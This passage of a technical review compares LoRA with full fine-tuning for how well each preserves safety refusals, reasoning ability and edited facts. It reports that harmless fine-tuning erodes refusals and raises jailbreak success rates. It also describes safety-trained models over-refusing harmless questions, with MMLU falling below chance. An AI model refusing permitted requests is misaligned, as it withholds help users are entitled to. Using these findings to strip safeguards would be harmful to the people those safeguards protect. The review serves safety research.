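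The remaining gap may not come from low rank. Cao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, while full fine-tuning also changed the feed-forward layers. Thinking Machines had found that LoRA on attention alone learns less, and nobody measured whether the two sets of models had learned the instruction data equally well. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, where Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmless preference data lost more refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

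Smaller effective steps therefore explain a large part of LoRA's advantage, and nearly all of it on AdvBench in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The rest, perhaps 20 points in the runs by Cao and colleagues, could reflect low rank, the choice of layers or weaker learning. Separating these causes would require sweeping the learning rate for both methods on the same layers and comparing refusals among models that do equally well on the new task, as Liu and colleagues did for general ability.

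Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest to the second half of that design, but they tested only LoRA and SafeLoRA, a variant that projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety training. Their study cannot rank LoRA against full fine-tuning, but it can show whether LoRA keeps refusals when the model has clearly learned something. They trained on four tasks with checkable answers and picked the most accurate checkpoint for each. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 68.5% on the math problems of GSM8K and from 48.1% to 74.1% on a set of science questions. Its share of harmful responses was 5.1% before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterward, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B also stayed close to its starting level on three tasks. Its measured share on the fourth, ARC, was 35.8%, but that figure is unreliable because single-letter replies were misjudged.

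Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, so here too the measured loss of refusals depends on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the decline is unclear.

### The part played by the data

The mild results on checkable tasks are partly due to the tasks themselves. In the LoRA experiments by Cao and colleagues, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K weakened refusals by 23 to 35 points. Instruction datasets also differ in how much they weaken refusals. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Kim and colleagues measured attack success rates of 18.46% with Alpaca, 15.96% with Dolly and 0% with a sample of ORCA about the same size as Dolly. That range is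 wider than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same paper.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether the harm comes from the content of the data or the process of training. It kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did much less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers, and one pass over the self-written Dolly answers made the model slightly safer. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models lost little general ability when training kept them close to answers they already gave. The result also means a comparison of methods on one dataset may not carry over to another.

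### Sensitive directions in the last layers

Guo and colleagues also offer an explanation of why refusals break so easily. They estimated the Fisher information matrix of each weight matrix separately for refusing harmful requests and for answering science questions from the SciQ dataset. Each eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix measures how sharply the model's output changes along one direction in weight space. In the Llama model before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. A small component of an update can therefore disturb refusals if it lies along the few sensitive directions.

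Extra safety training shrank the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then partly reversed this at the end of the network. In the last layer, the largest eigenvalue of the feed-forward layer's output matrix grew by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that the last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

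The growth in sensitivity may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. This gradient is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, because the log-probability can hardly rise further, and it grows when the model becomes less certain for any reason. The location of the change is more informative, since sensitivity in the middle layers continued to fall.

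According to Guo and colleagues, LoRA protects refusals by limiting movement along these sensitive directions. They report sharpness measurements only for full fine-tuning, so their claim about LoRA rests on its attack success rates. Their results with ASAM, a full fine-tuning method that seeks out regions where the loss is flat, are evidence against the claim. If flatness were the main source of protection, ASAM should do about as well as LoRA. After fine-tuning the released models on 100 examples, the attack success rate with ASAM was 63.3% on Llama and 32.7% on Qwen, compared with 2.4% and 4.5% with LoRA. ASAM used the same learning rate as ordinary full fine-tuning, so step size is again the simpler explanation.

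### Swapping activations between models

To look for a cause directly, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one model's internal state into another while both process the same prompt. They worked with the Llama version that had 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, at the point where the model produces the first token of its answer. Let $z_t$ be the score the model gives to token $t$. The refusal margin compares the best-scoring token that typically opens a refusal, from a set $R$, with the best one that typically opens a compliant answer, from a set $C$:

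$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t.$$

For each layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's state with the state from the model before fine-tuning, and measured how much of the lost margin returned:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}}.$$

The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. The reverse swap, from the fine-tuned model into the earlier one, turned the margin negative.

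The 96.9% recovery at the last layer follows almost entirely from how the model works, so it is weak evidence that the last layer caused the loss. The model computes its token scores from the last layer's state $h_L$ alone, as $z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$, where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the state and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into scores. Replacing $h_L$ therefore replaces nearly the whole calculation and must restore nearly all of the margin, whichever layer caused the loss. The missing 3.1% can only come from changes in $W_U$ and the rescaling. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative, and they suggest that much of the change takes place late.

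Cao and colleagues find that the difference starts earlier in the network. In their probe measurements just before the answer, models that had kept their refusals and models that had lost them began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and by the halfway point in five of eight models. Most of those models had LoRA on the attention matrices, so the two studies may partly describe different kinds of update. Either way, an explanation based only on the last layer is probably too narrow.

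### Getting refusals back

Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. As in the similar experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model may have learned to refuse everything. The scores reported after recovery come from MMLU and two other question-answering tests, which do not measure how the model responds to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

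A second experiment left the weights unchanged and made the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 examples. Since the phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful, whatever the model needed to finish the refusal must have survived the fine-tuning. The tendency of any fluent model to continue as it began would not alone explain why the phrase worked so much better in the model with more safety training.

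Cao and colleagues' probes at the end of the request support the same reading, but some information does seem to fade later. In the models with weakened refusals, new probes fitted just before the answer recovered 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the old probes. Rearrangement that a new probe could adapt to therefore accounts for only about half of the apparent loss.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that both LoRA and full fine-tuning override refusals rather than erase them. General ability did not recover along with refusals in the most heavily damaged models. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples scored 30.6% on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and only 32.7% after the 50 safety examples that restored its refusals. In the fully fine-tuned versions with 10,000 extra safety examples, this repair lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no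 reading questions, by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. After LoRA on the same 5,000 examples, the repair changed BoolQ accuracy by less than a point for both.

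## Reasoning ability after later safety training

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. That training tends to weaken refusals, so developers often add safety training afterward. The safety training teaches the model to refuse, but it may weaken the reasoning ability the model learned earlier. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training.

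Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples have long thoughts that vary with the request. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

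| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal thus lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. On two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of one of these models, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text harms accuracy less.

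### Refusing harmless questions

Some of the accuracy is lost because models decline to answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller s1.1-7B the same DirectRefusal training. Before this training, the model answered all of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark. Afterward, it answered only about half, and many of its replies repeated the stock sentence from the training data.

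Coding tests suggest that safety training can override a model's coding ability without erasing it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that standard test software starts the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. This sentence made fully fine-tuned models write code when they would otherwise often have refused, so the researchers removed it.

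The wording of the safety data also matters. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal thoughts and answers in its own words, then repeated full fine-tuning with the same settings. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before safety training. It fell to 18.5% after training on the original data and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten data, so rewriting avoided about three quarters of the loss. The share of safe responses was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data.

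One possible reason is that text to which the model assigns low probability produces larger gradients, which change the weights more. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients that different safety responses produced in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. A fixed refusal produced a gradient with a norm of 58.6, about eight times the 7.3 for natural responses written for each request.

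### LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured safety on StrongREJECT and reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME), GPQA and two coding benchmarks. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate, while LoRA kept most of their accuracy.

With rank-4 adapters on the feed-forward layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the best checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and both coding tests, and fell slightly short on GPQA. Their safety score was about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but with a small, persistent loss of accuracy.

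The latest version of the paper finds that rank 1 is enough, and often best. In tests of ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the largest model, reasoning changed little up to rank 8 and was worse at rank 64. Safety also fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, but full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimize.

Updating only a small part of the model also worked. A rank-1 adapter on the up projection, the matrix that expands each token's vector inside a feed-forward layer, did about as well as adapters on all the feed-forward matrices. Restricting that adapter to layers 17 to 32 of 48 hurt results only a little, while restricting it to early or late layers made them clearly worse.

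The training settings favored LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, although LoRA's rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also trained for ten passes, compared with five for full fine-tuning. LoRA clearly learned to refuse, so weak learning doesn't explain its advantage, but a lower rate might have preserved more reasoning ability under full fine-tuning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. A thousand examples may be far more than a model needs to learn to refuse, although training on ten caused about as many refusals of harmless questions as training on a thousand.

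*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compares the methods using the tenfold ratio of learning rates. It trained ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, on 4,000 safety examples built from jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get past refusals. Scores for two of its three models are shown below, in percent.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
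| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 |

The Llama runs allow a fairer comparison because both methods almost eliminated successful jailbreaks. LoRA kept nearly all of the model's mathematical accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost 13 points. The MMLU score of 9.3% is far below chance, which is consistent with the paper's observation that such models often refused harmless questions.

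In one case, LoRA training preserved reasoning but did not teach the model to refuse. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are compressed to 4 bits. The reasoning score stayed at 58.0%, but the scores on three safety tests were identical to the original model's, so the adapter had practically no effect. Training on the rewritten data with the same settings gave scores of 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety.

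LoRA can also weaken earlier abilities more than full fine-tuning does. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example responses and then on preference pairs. Both resulting models scored above 99.8% on the safety test StrongREJECT. The score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with full fine-tuning and to 16.8% with LoRA. LoRA also caused the larger drop on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

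### A theorem about spare rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain LoRA's advantage with a linear model. An old and a new task depend on perpendicular input directions, but the new task's inputs also contain faint noise along the old directions. To fit the new task perfectly, the model must ignore this noise, so full fine-tuning eventually sets the old weights to zero. LoRA spends its limited rank on the new task first. If its rank exceeds what the new task needs by $s$, the loss on the old task is at most about

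$$C\,\frac{s}{d},$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero, and $d$ is the stable rank of the old weights. An old ability spread over many directions would therefore lose little.

This applies to training that has run to completion. Suppose the signal has strength 1, the noise 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 steps of gradient descent, full fine-tuning has learned more than 99.99% of the new weights and shrunk the old ones by only 0.1%. In this model, stopping training early enough would protect the old task even without a rank limit.

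The theorem implies that LoRA should work less well when the old ability needs few directions. LoRA did give a poor trade-off in a test on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the old ability was following instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions takes fewer directions than reasoning. But LoRA worked well on the larger chat models in "Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace", so the kind of ability can't be the whole explanation.

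### Overlap with the model's main directions

Both LoRA studies also tested whether safety updates avoid the directions in which the original weights are strongest. "Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace" took the eight strongest input directions of the update, $V_\Delta$, and of the original matrix, $V_0$, and computed the 64 cosines in $V_\Delta^\top V_0$. It measured overlap by the largest cosine and reported the five matrices in each model with the highest overlap. These values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

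LoRA's values are close to chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 random cosines would typically be about 0.04, and the largest across some 200 matrices about 0.06. The value for full fine-tuning is clearly above chance, but two subspaces can have one cosine of 0.4 and still overlap very little. If the other 63 cosines were zero, the subspace overlap defined earlier, which averages over all eight directions, would be $0.4^2/8 = 0.02$.

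Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a much smaller difference. On the 14-billion-parameter model, they measured how much of each update lay along the 16 strongest input or output directions of the original matrix. They also used two measures that covered the whole matrix. LoRA's overlap was lower for most kinds of matrix, but often only slightly. Much of the disagreement may arise because they averaged over layers, while the other study looked at the most extreme matrices.

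Neither measure shows which directions reasoning uses. An update could be perpendicular to the eight strongest directions and still act on any of the other 4,088. Ponkshe and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether safety occupies a distinct subspace.

### Larger updates with smaller effects

"Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace" found that LoRA preserved general ability better than full fine-tuning, even though LoRA's updates had larger Frobenius norms in most layers. The norm of the update therefore did not determine how much ability was lost. LoRA also shifted the model's hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions but more on jailbreak prompts.

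The singular value decomposition shows how a larger update can have a smaller effect on an input $x$:

$$\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top x)^2.$$

A rank-one update with a smaller norm can change the output more than one with a larger norm. For an input $x$ of length 1, an update with norm 2 and an input direction whose cosine with $x$ is 0.1 changes the output by 0.2. An update with norm 1 and a cosine of 0.4 changes it by 0.4.

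The hidden-state result partly reflects the refusals, because the paper measured the shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. A model that has started to refuse harmless questions would show a large shift there regardless of the geometry of its update.

Comparisons within full fine-tuning are further evidence that the size of an update alone doesn't explain the damage to reasoning. Adding ordinary instructions to the safety data made the updates much larger, yet Llama scored 63.4% on MMLU with this mixture and 9.3% with safety data alone. Preference training on safety data made much smaller updates than training on refusals, but the score still fell to 11.8%. Kim and colleagues reduced the damage by halving an update, which changed its size but not its direction. Size can predict damage among scaled copies of one update but fail to rank updates that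 point in different directions.

### Reducing overlap on purpose

Lower overlap may preserve reasoning, or it may merely accompany some other property of LoRA training. To find out, Xue and Mirzasoleiman first added a penalty on overlap to the training loss. Changing the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. They then tried projecting the finished LoRA update away from the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix on each side:

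$$\Delta W \leftarrow \lambda\,(I - U_{64}U_{64}^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_{64}V_{64}^\top).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the projection made the model less safe, so at least part of the refusal behavior depended on the original model's main directions. Scaling up what remained after the projection by up to 25% compensated for this. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best projected version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA. It was slightly better on one coding benchmark and slightly worse on the other.

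These gains are too small and inconsistent to establish overlap as the cause. LoRA had lost little reasoning ability, so there was little to recover. Applying the projection to a full fine-tuning update, where both the overlap and the loss are larger, would be a stronger test.

Sun and colleagues have better evidence that direction matters, but they measured a different kind of overlap. During safety training, they computed gradients on small sets of examples about helpfulness and truthfulness, and removed the components along those gradients from every safety gradient. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on responses and then preferences, removing them raised the IFEval score from 51.9% to 64.0%, close to the original 64.3%. Safety on StrongREJECT also rose slightly, but MMLU fell by 1.5 points.

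The projection's benefit depended on keeping its directions up to date. Preference training alone lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. With the projection, accuracy was 3.35% when Sun and colleagues recomputed the directions every five steps, but 1.50% when they never updated them. Removing any two arbitrary directions was evidently not enough. The method protects directions that the old tasks are sensitive to, which need not be the strongest directions of the weight matrices. The tests covered chat models, so they don't show that the projection would prevent the large losses in reasoning models.

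### How long the new refusals last

Refusals added by LoRA may disappear when someone fine-tunes the model again. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three models without earlier safety training. They trained each on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. When the models learned fixed refusal sentences, the share of harmful responses rose from 49.3% to 74.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 23.9% to 86.5% on Mistral-7B and from 41.9% to 79.8% on Llama-3-8B.

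Training on responses that explained why a request was harmful left all three models safer at the end than training on fixed refusals. With explanations, the final rates were between 58.7% and 70.1%. Much of this advantage existed before the Alpaca training. Qwen's rate rose more with explanations than with fixed refusals, by 29.9 points compared with 25.6. Only Llama's rate rose clearly less with explanations, by 25.5 points compared with 38.0.

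Zhang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the two kinds of response and then continued training them on GSM8K. The adapter trained on responses with explanations kept a higher refusal rate, but the experiment did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. In "Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace", safety gains from LoRA kept growing over three rounds, but each round added more safety data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals with DirectRefusal, which relies on the kind of fixed wording that faded in the Alpaca experiment, so those refusals may be fragile. Testing this would require fine-tuning Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA and full fine-tuning models on the same harmless data and comparing the refusals that remain.

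## Edited facts after further fine-tuning

Knowledge edits make it easier to tell which part of a fine-tuning update damaged an earlier behavior. An editing method computes the change to the weights, so researchers know its layers, directions and size before fine-tuning starts, whereas nobody knows exactly which weights produce a refusal or a chain of reasoning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng and colleagues used such edits to compare full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. They made most of the edits with two methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

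### How an edit enters the weights

Both methods treat part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. As the model reads "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", a matrix $W$ in the layer receives a key vector $k$ at the last token of the product's name and returns a value $v = Wk$, which later layers turn into "Microsoft". To make the model answer "Apple", the editing method first searches for a value that produces this answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ retrieves it. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) describes an earlier method, ROME, as inserting one key-value pair by solving a constrained least-squares problem, and MEMIT as its successor for thousands of facts.

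MEMIT collects the keys of all the new facts as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the desired changes to their values as the columns of $R$. It then looks for the update that minimizes

$$\|\Delta W K - R\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W k\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the new facts come out right. The second, an average over keys from ordinary text, is small when other outputs stay the same. The solution is

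$$\Delta W = RK^\top\big(KK^\top + \lambda C\big)^{-1}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

Cheng and colleagues published a configuration for Llama 3.1 in which $C$ is computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ is 15,000, and MEMIT spreads the change over five early layers. The update for $n$ facts has rank at most $n$ in each matrix. Because the formula contains the inverse of a matrix dominated by $C$, the edit acts more strongly along input directions that seldom occur in ordinary text.

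AlphaEdit makes this preference a strict rule by allowing only updates of the form $\Delta W = MP$, where $P$ is the projection onto the directions in which $C$ is practically zero. Any existing key $k$ perpendicular to those directions gives $MPk = 0$ and so still retrieves its old value. LoRA's null-space guarantee works the same way, except that the inputs AlphaEdit protects are chosen deliberately.

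### Opposite rankings on GPT-J and Llama 2

Cheng and colleagues built 216 configurations from five models, two sets of facts, the two editing methods, edit counts of up to 10,000, and the three forms of fine-tuning or none. zsRE contains questions about real facts, which the model must answer correctly. CounterFact contains false statements, and an edit succeeds if the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one. After editing, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense questions from eight datasets, using rank 8 for LoRA.

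The researchers could not edit a distilled DeepSeek model well enough to test it further. Their figures for Llama 3.1 can't support a conclusion, because they include a negative success rate (−2.31%) and nearly all the LoRA figures end in the same two decimal digits. That leaves results for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT2-XL (1.6 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion).

The table shows the share of editing success lost on zsRE, calculated from the published success rates and averaged over both editing methods and three edit counts. The last three columns show the same models' average scores on the eight commonsense datasets after fine-tuning without prior editing. All figures are percentages.

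| Model | Lost, LoRA | Lost, DoRA | Lost, full | Task, LoRA | Task, DoRA | Task, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.7 | 24.1 | 4.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 44.8 | 42.3 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 2 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 54.6 |

Full fine-tuning removed an average of 38.1% of editing success across the three models, more than LoRA or DoRA. The average doesn't describe any of the models well, because full fine-tuning removed about a fifth as much as LoRA on GPT-J but three times as much as LoRA on Llama 2.

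GPT-J also learned the new task badly under full fine-tuning. Guessing on the eight datasets would score about 35% on average, so the model had learned little beyond how to give an answer in the expected form. Its edits may have survived because training had barely changed what it knew. GPT-J learned far more with LoRA and DoRA, which may be why it lost more of its edits.

On Llama 2, full fine-tuning learned less than LoRA but destroyed more edits, so weak learning can't explain why more edits survived under LoRA. Full fine-tuning also badly damaged the model's original knowledge. CounterFact's neighborhood questions test facts that the edits should leave alone. Before any editing or fine-tuning, Llama 2 preferred the true answer to the false one on 91.4% of these questions. After full fine-tuning of the unedited model, the figure was 50.0%, which is chance level. After LoRA fine-tuning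 of the same model, it was 91.3%.

Cheng and colleagues argue that catastrophic forgetting isn't the cause, because models that were edited and then fine-tuned did about as well on the eight commonsense datasets as models that were only fine-tuned. But the models had just been trained on those datasets, so the scores don't rule out forgetting on other tasks.

The paper did not match the learning rates either. It gives one range for its fine-tuning runs, from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and reports no sweep. Even if LoRA used the top of that range and full fine-tuning the bottom, LoRA's rate would be only five times as high, half the usual ratio. The reversal between GPT-J and Llama 2 could therefore have occurred because the same training settings suit the two models differently. The reversal still shows that neither method reliably protects edits under a fixed training recipe.

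### Edits with little left to lose

A percentage loss can also mislead because the model could already answer some of the questions correctly before editing. The facts in zsRE are real, and the unedited Llama 2 answered 45.6% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits the figure was 93.2%, and LoRA then lowered it to 50.5%. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, this is a loss of 46%. But a LoRA-tuned Llama 2 without any edits scored 46.9%, so the edits now added less than 4 points, down from 48 before LoRA.

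A major reason for LoRA's low average loss on Llama 2 is that many of the MEMIT edits had little effect to begin with. Success reached only 51.4% with 1,000 MEMIT edits and 48.6% with 10,000, barely above the unedited model, so fine-tuning had almost nothing to remove. The 100 MEMIT edits had worked, and there LoRA lowered success from 86.0% to 76.3%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 22.7%. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, there was almost no difference between the two methods because both removed nearly all of the edits' effect.

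LoRA's effect on Llama 2 is also relevant to whether rank is a useful predictor. The update for a thousand edits can have a rank of up to 1,000 in each edited matrix, far too high for a rank-8 adapter to cancel, so LoRA must have overridden most of the edits without cancelling the update. The edits remain in the frozen matrices, which LoRA doesn't change, so removing the adapter would restore all of them.

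### DoRA compared with LoRA

Cheng and colleagues report an average loss of 28.7% for LoRA and 29.9% for DoRA, and conclude that DoRA is slightly better at removing edits. But the average losses calculated from their success rates are 30.5% for LoRA and 28.7% for DoRA, which reverses the ranking. The column labels in their table of losses were probably swapped, because the "DoRA" column contains the values calculated from LoRA's success rates and vice versa. Some individual entries also don't match the success rates.

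Even with the labels corrected, it is unclear whether LoRA or DoRA removes more edits. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the DoRA results for both GPT-J and Llama 2 match the results from before fine-tuning to two decimals on all three measures. Training on 170,000 examples is unlikely to leave every score unchanged, so these may be copies of the earlier figures. Without those two settings, the average loss is 31.0% for LoRA and 32.3% for DoRA, so DoRA again removes more edits. That lead depends on one result, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, where success fell to 23.6% with DoRA and 50.0% with LoRA. If that result is also excluded, the averages are 30.1% for LoRA and 29.5% for DoRA.

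In 13 of those last 15 settings, DoRA's and LoRA's losses differ by about three percentage points or less. The two methods were also close in the comparisons of general ability under tuned learning rates. DoRA's updates can have full rank, but these results give no evidence that this makes it lose more edits than LoRA.

The researchers also introduced a flip ratio, the share of successful edits that later fail, which would have kept new successes from hiding losses, but the reported figures are hard to use. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J with CounterFact, the ratio under LoRA is 22.4%, yet overall success fell only from 99.1% to 94.3%. Only 0.9% of the edits had failed at first, too few for later successes to make up the difference.

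### Edited facts and original facts

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares edited facts with facts from pretraining in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Wen and Zhang edited 50 facts that the model had known and used 100 other known facts as a control. They removed training text that shared keywords with any of these facts. For each task, they stopped every run at the same validation loss or accuracy, which makes the editing methods comparable. All the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, without LoRA or DoRA.

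After instruction tuning of Llama 3 8B, retention was as follows, in percent:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Original facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

MALMEN computes edits with a second network trained in advance. Even its edited facts were more fragile than the original facts when measured from the start of fine-tuning. The edited facts were at 100% after editing, while the original facts had already fallen to about 80% during editing and hardly changed during fine-tuning. The two appear equally durable if the drop during editing is counted as well.

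Further fine-tuning can remove an edit even when the edited model gives the new answer a high probability. In one case, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and ROME changed the answer to "Apple" with a probability of 99%. After two passes over unrelated web text, the leading answers were "Intel" at 25%, "Nokia" at 15% and "Google" at 8%. If fine-tuning had cancelled the edit in the weights, "Microsoft" should have returned, but it was not among the top three. Wen and Zhang found the same pattern across their edits. In most cases, a related word replaced the lost fact. Cheng and colleagues also saw this pattern, for example when an edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia" and fine-tuning then changed it to "London". They also give an example in which the original answer returned.

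The format of the new data also mattered. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least when the fine-tuning data were web text, film reviews or instructions. When the data were short factual statements like the ones used for editing, ROME's edits survived best. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to that format. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J had a success rate of 89.9% after DoRA training on commonsense questions, but 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts to answer. They caution that their settings may not have suited HotpotQA.

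### Training around the edit

Since the edited layers are known, developers could freeze them and train the rest. Wen and Zhang got good results this way. They edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only a five-layer window. Retention of the edited facts was lowest when the window was centered on layer 10. In another test, they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after the fortieth, and edited facts survived as well as original ones. These runs needed more passes to reach the same stopping point, so the better retention was not due to the model learning less.

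Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 100 edits from CounterFact to Llama 2, then fine-tuned it with DoRA. Edit success was 98% after training all layers, 66% after training only the edited layers, and 72% after training only the others. Surprisingly, this would mean that training part of the model damages the edits more than training all of it.

The comparison seems to mix two models. The 98%, along with the two scores reported beside it, matches the paper's result for GPT2-XL exactly, and so do the scores given for the model before editing. Elsewhere the paper puts Llama 2 at 61% after DoRA on all layers. If that is the right figure, the strange result disappears:

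| Layers trained on Llama 2 | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| Edited only | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Unedited only | 72.0 | 60.3 |

Freezing the edited layers helps a little, but most of the damage remains. On GPT-J, it didn't help at all. For 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, edit success was 89.9% after training all layers, 86.4% after training only the unedited layers and 95.8% after training only the edited layers. Training only the edited layers also led to much less learning, with an average of 40.5% on the eight commonsense datasets, compared with 67.1% for training all layers.

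A frozen edit can fail because the rest of the model has changed. Earlier layers may change the key it receives, and later layers may use its value differently. Training only the last few layers avoids the first problem, which may be why Wen and Zhang's edits in layer 1 did so well.

### AlphaEdit and orthogonality as protection

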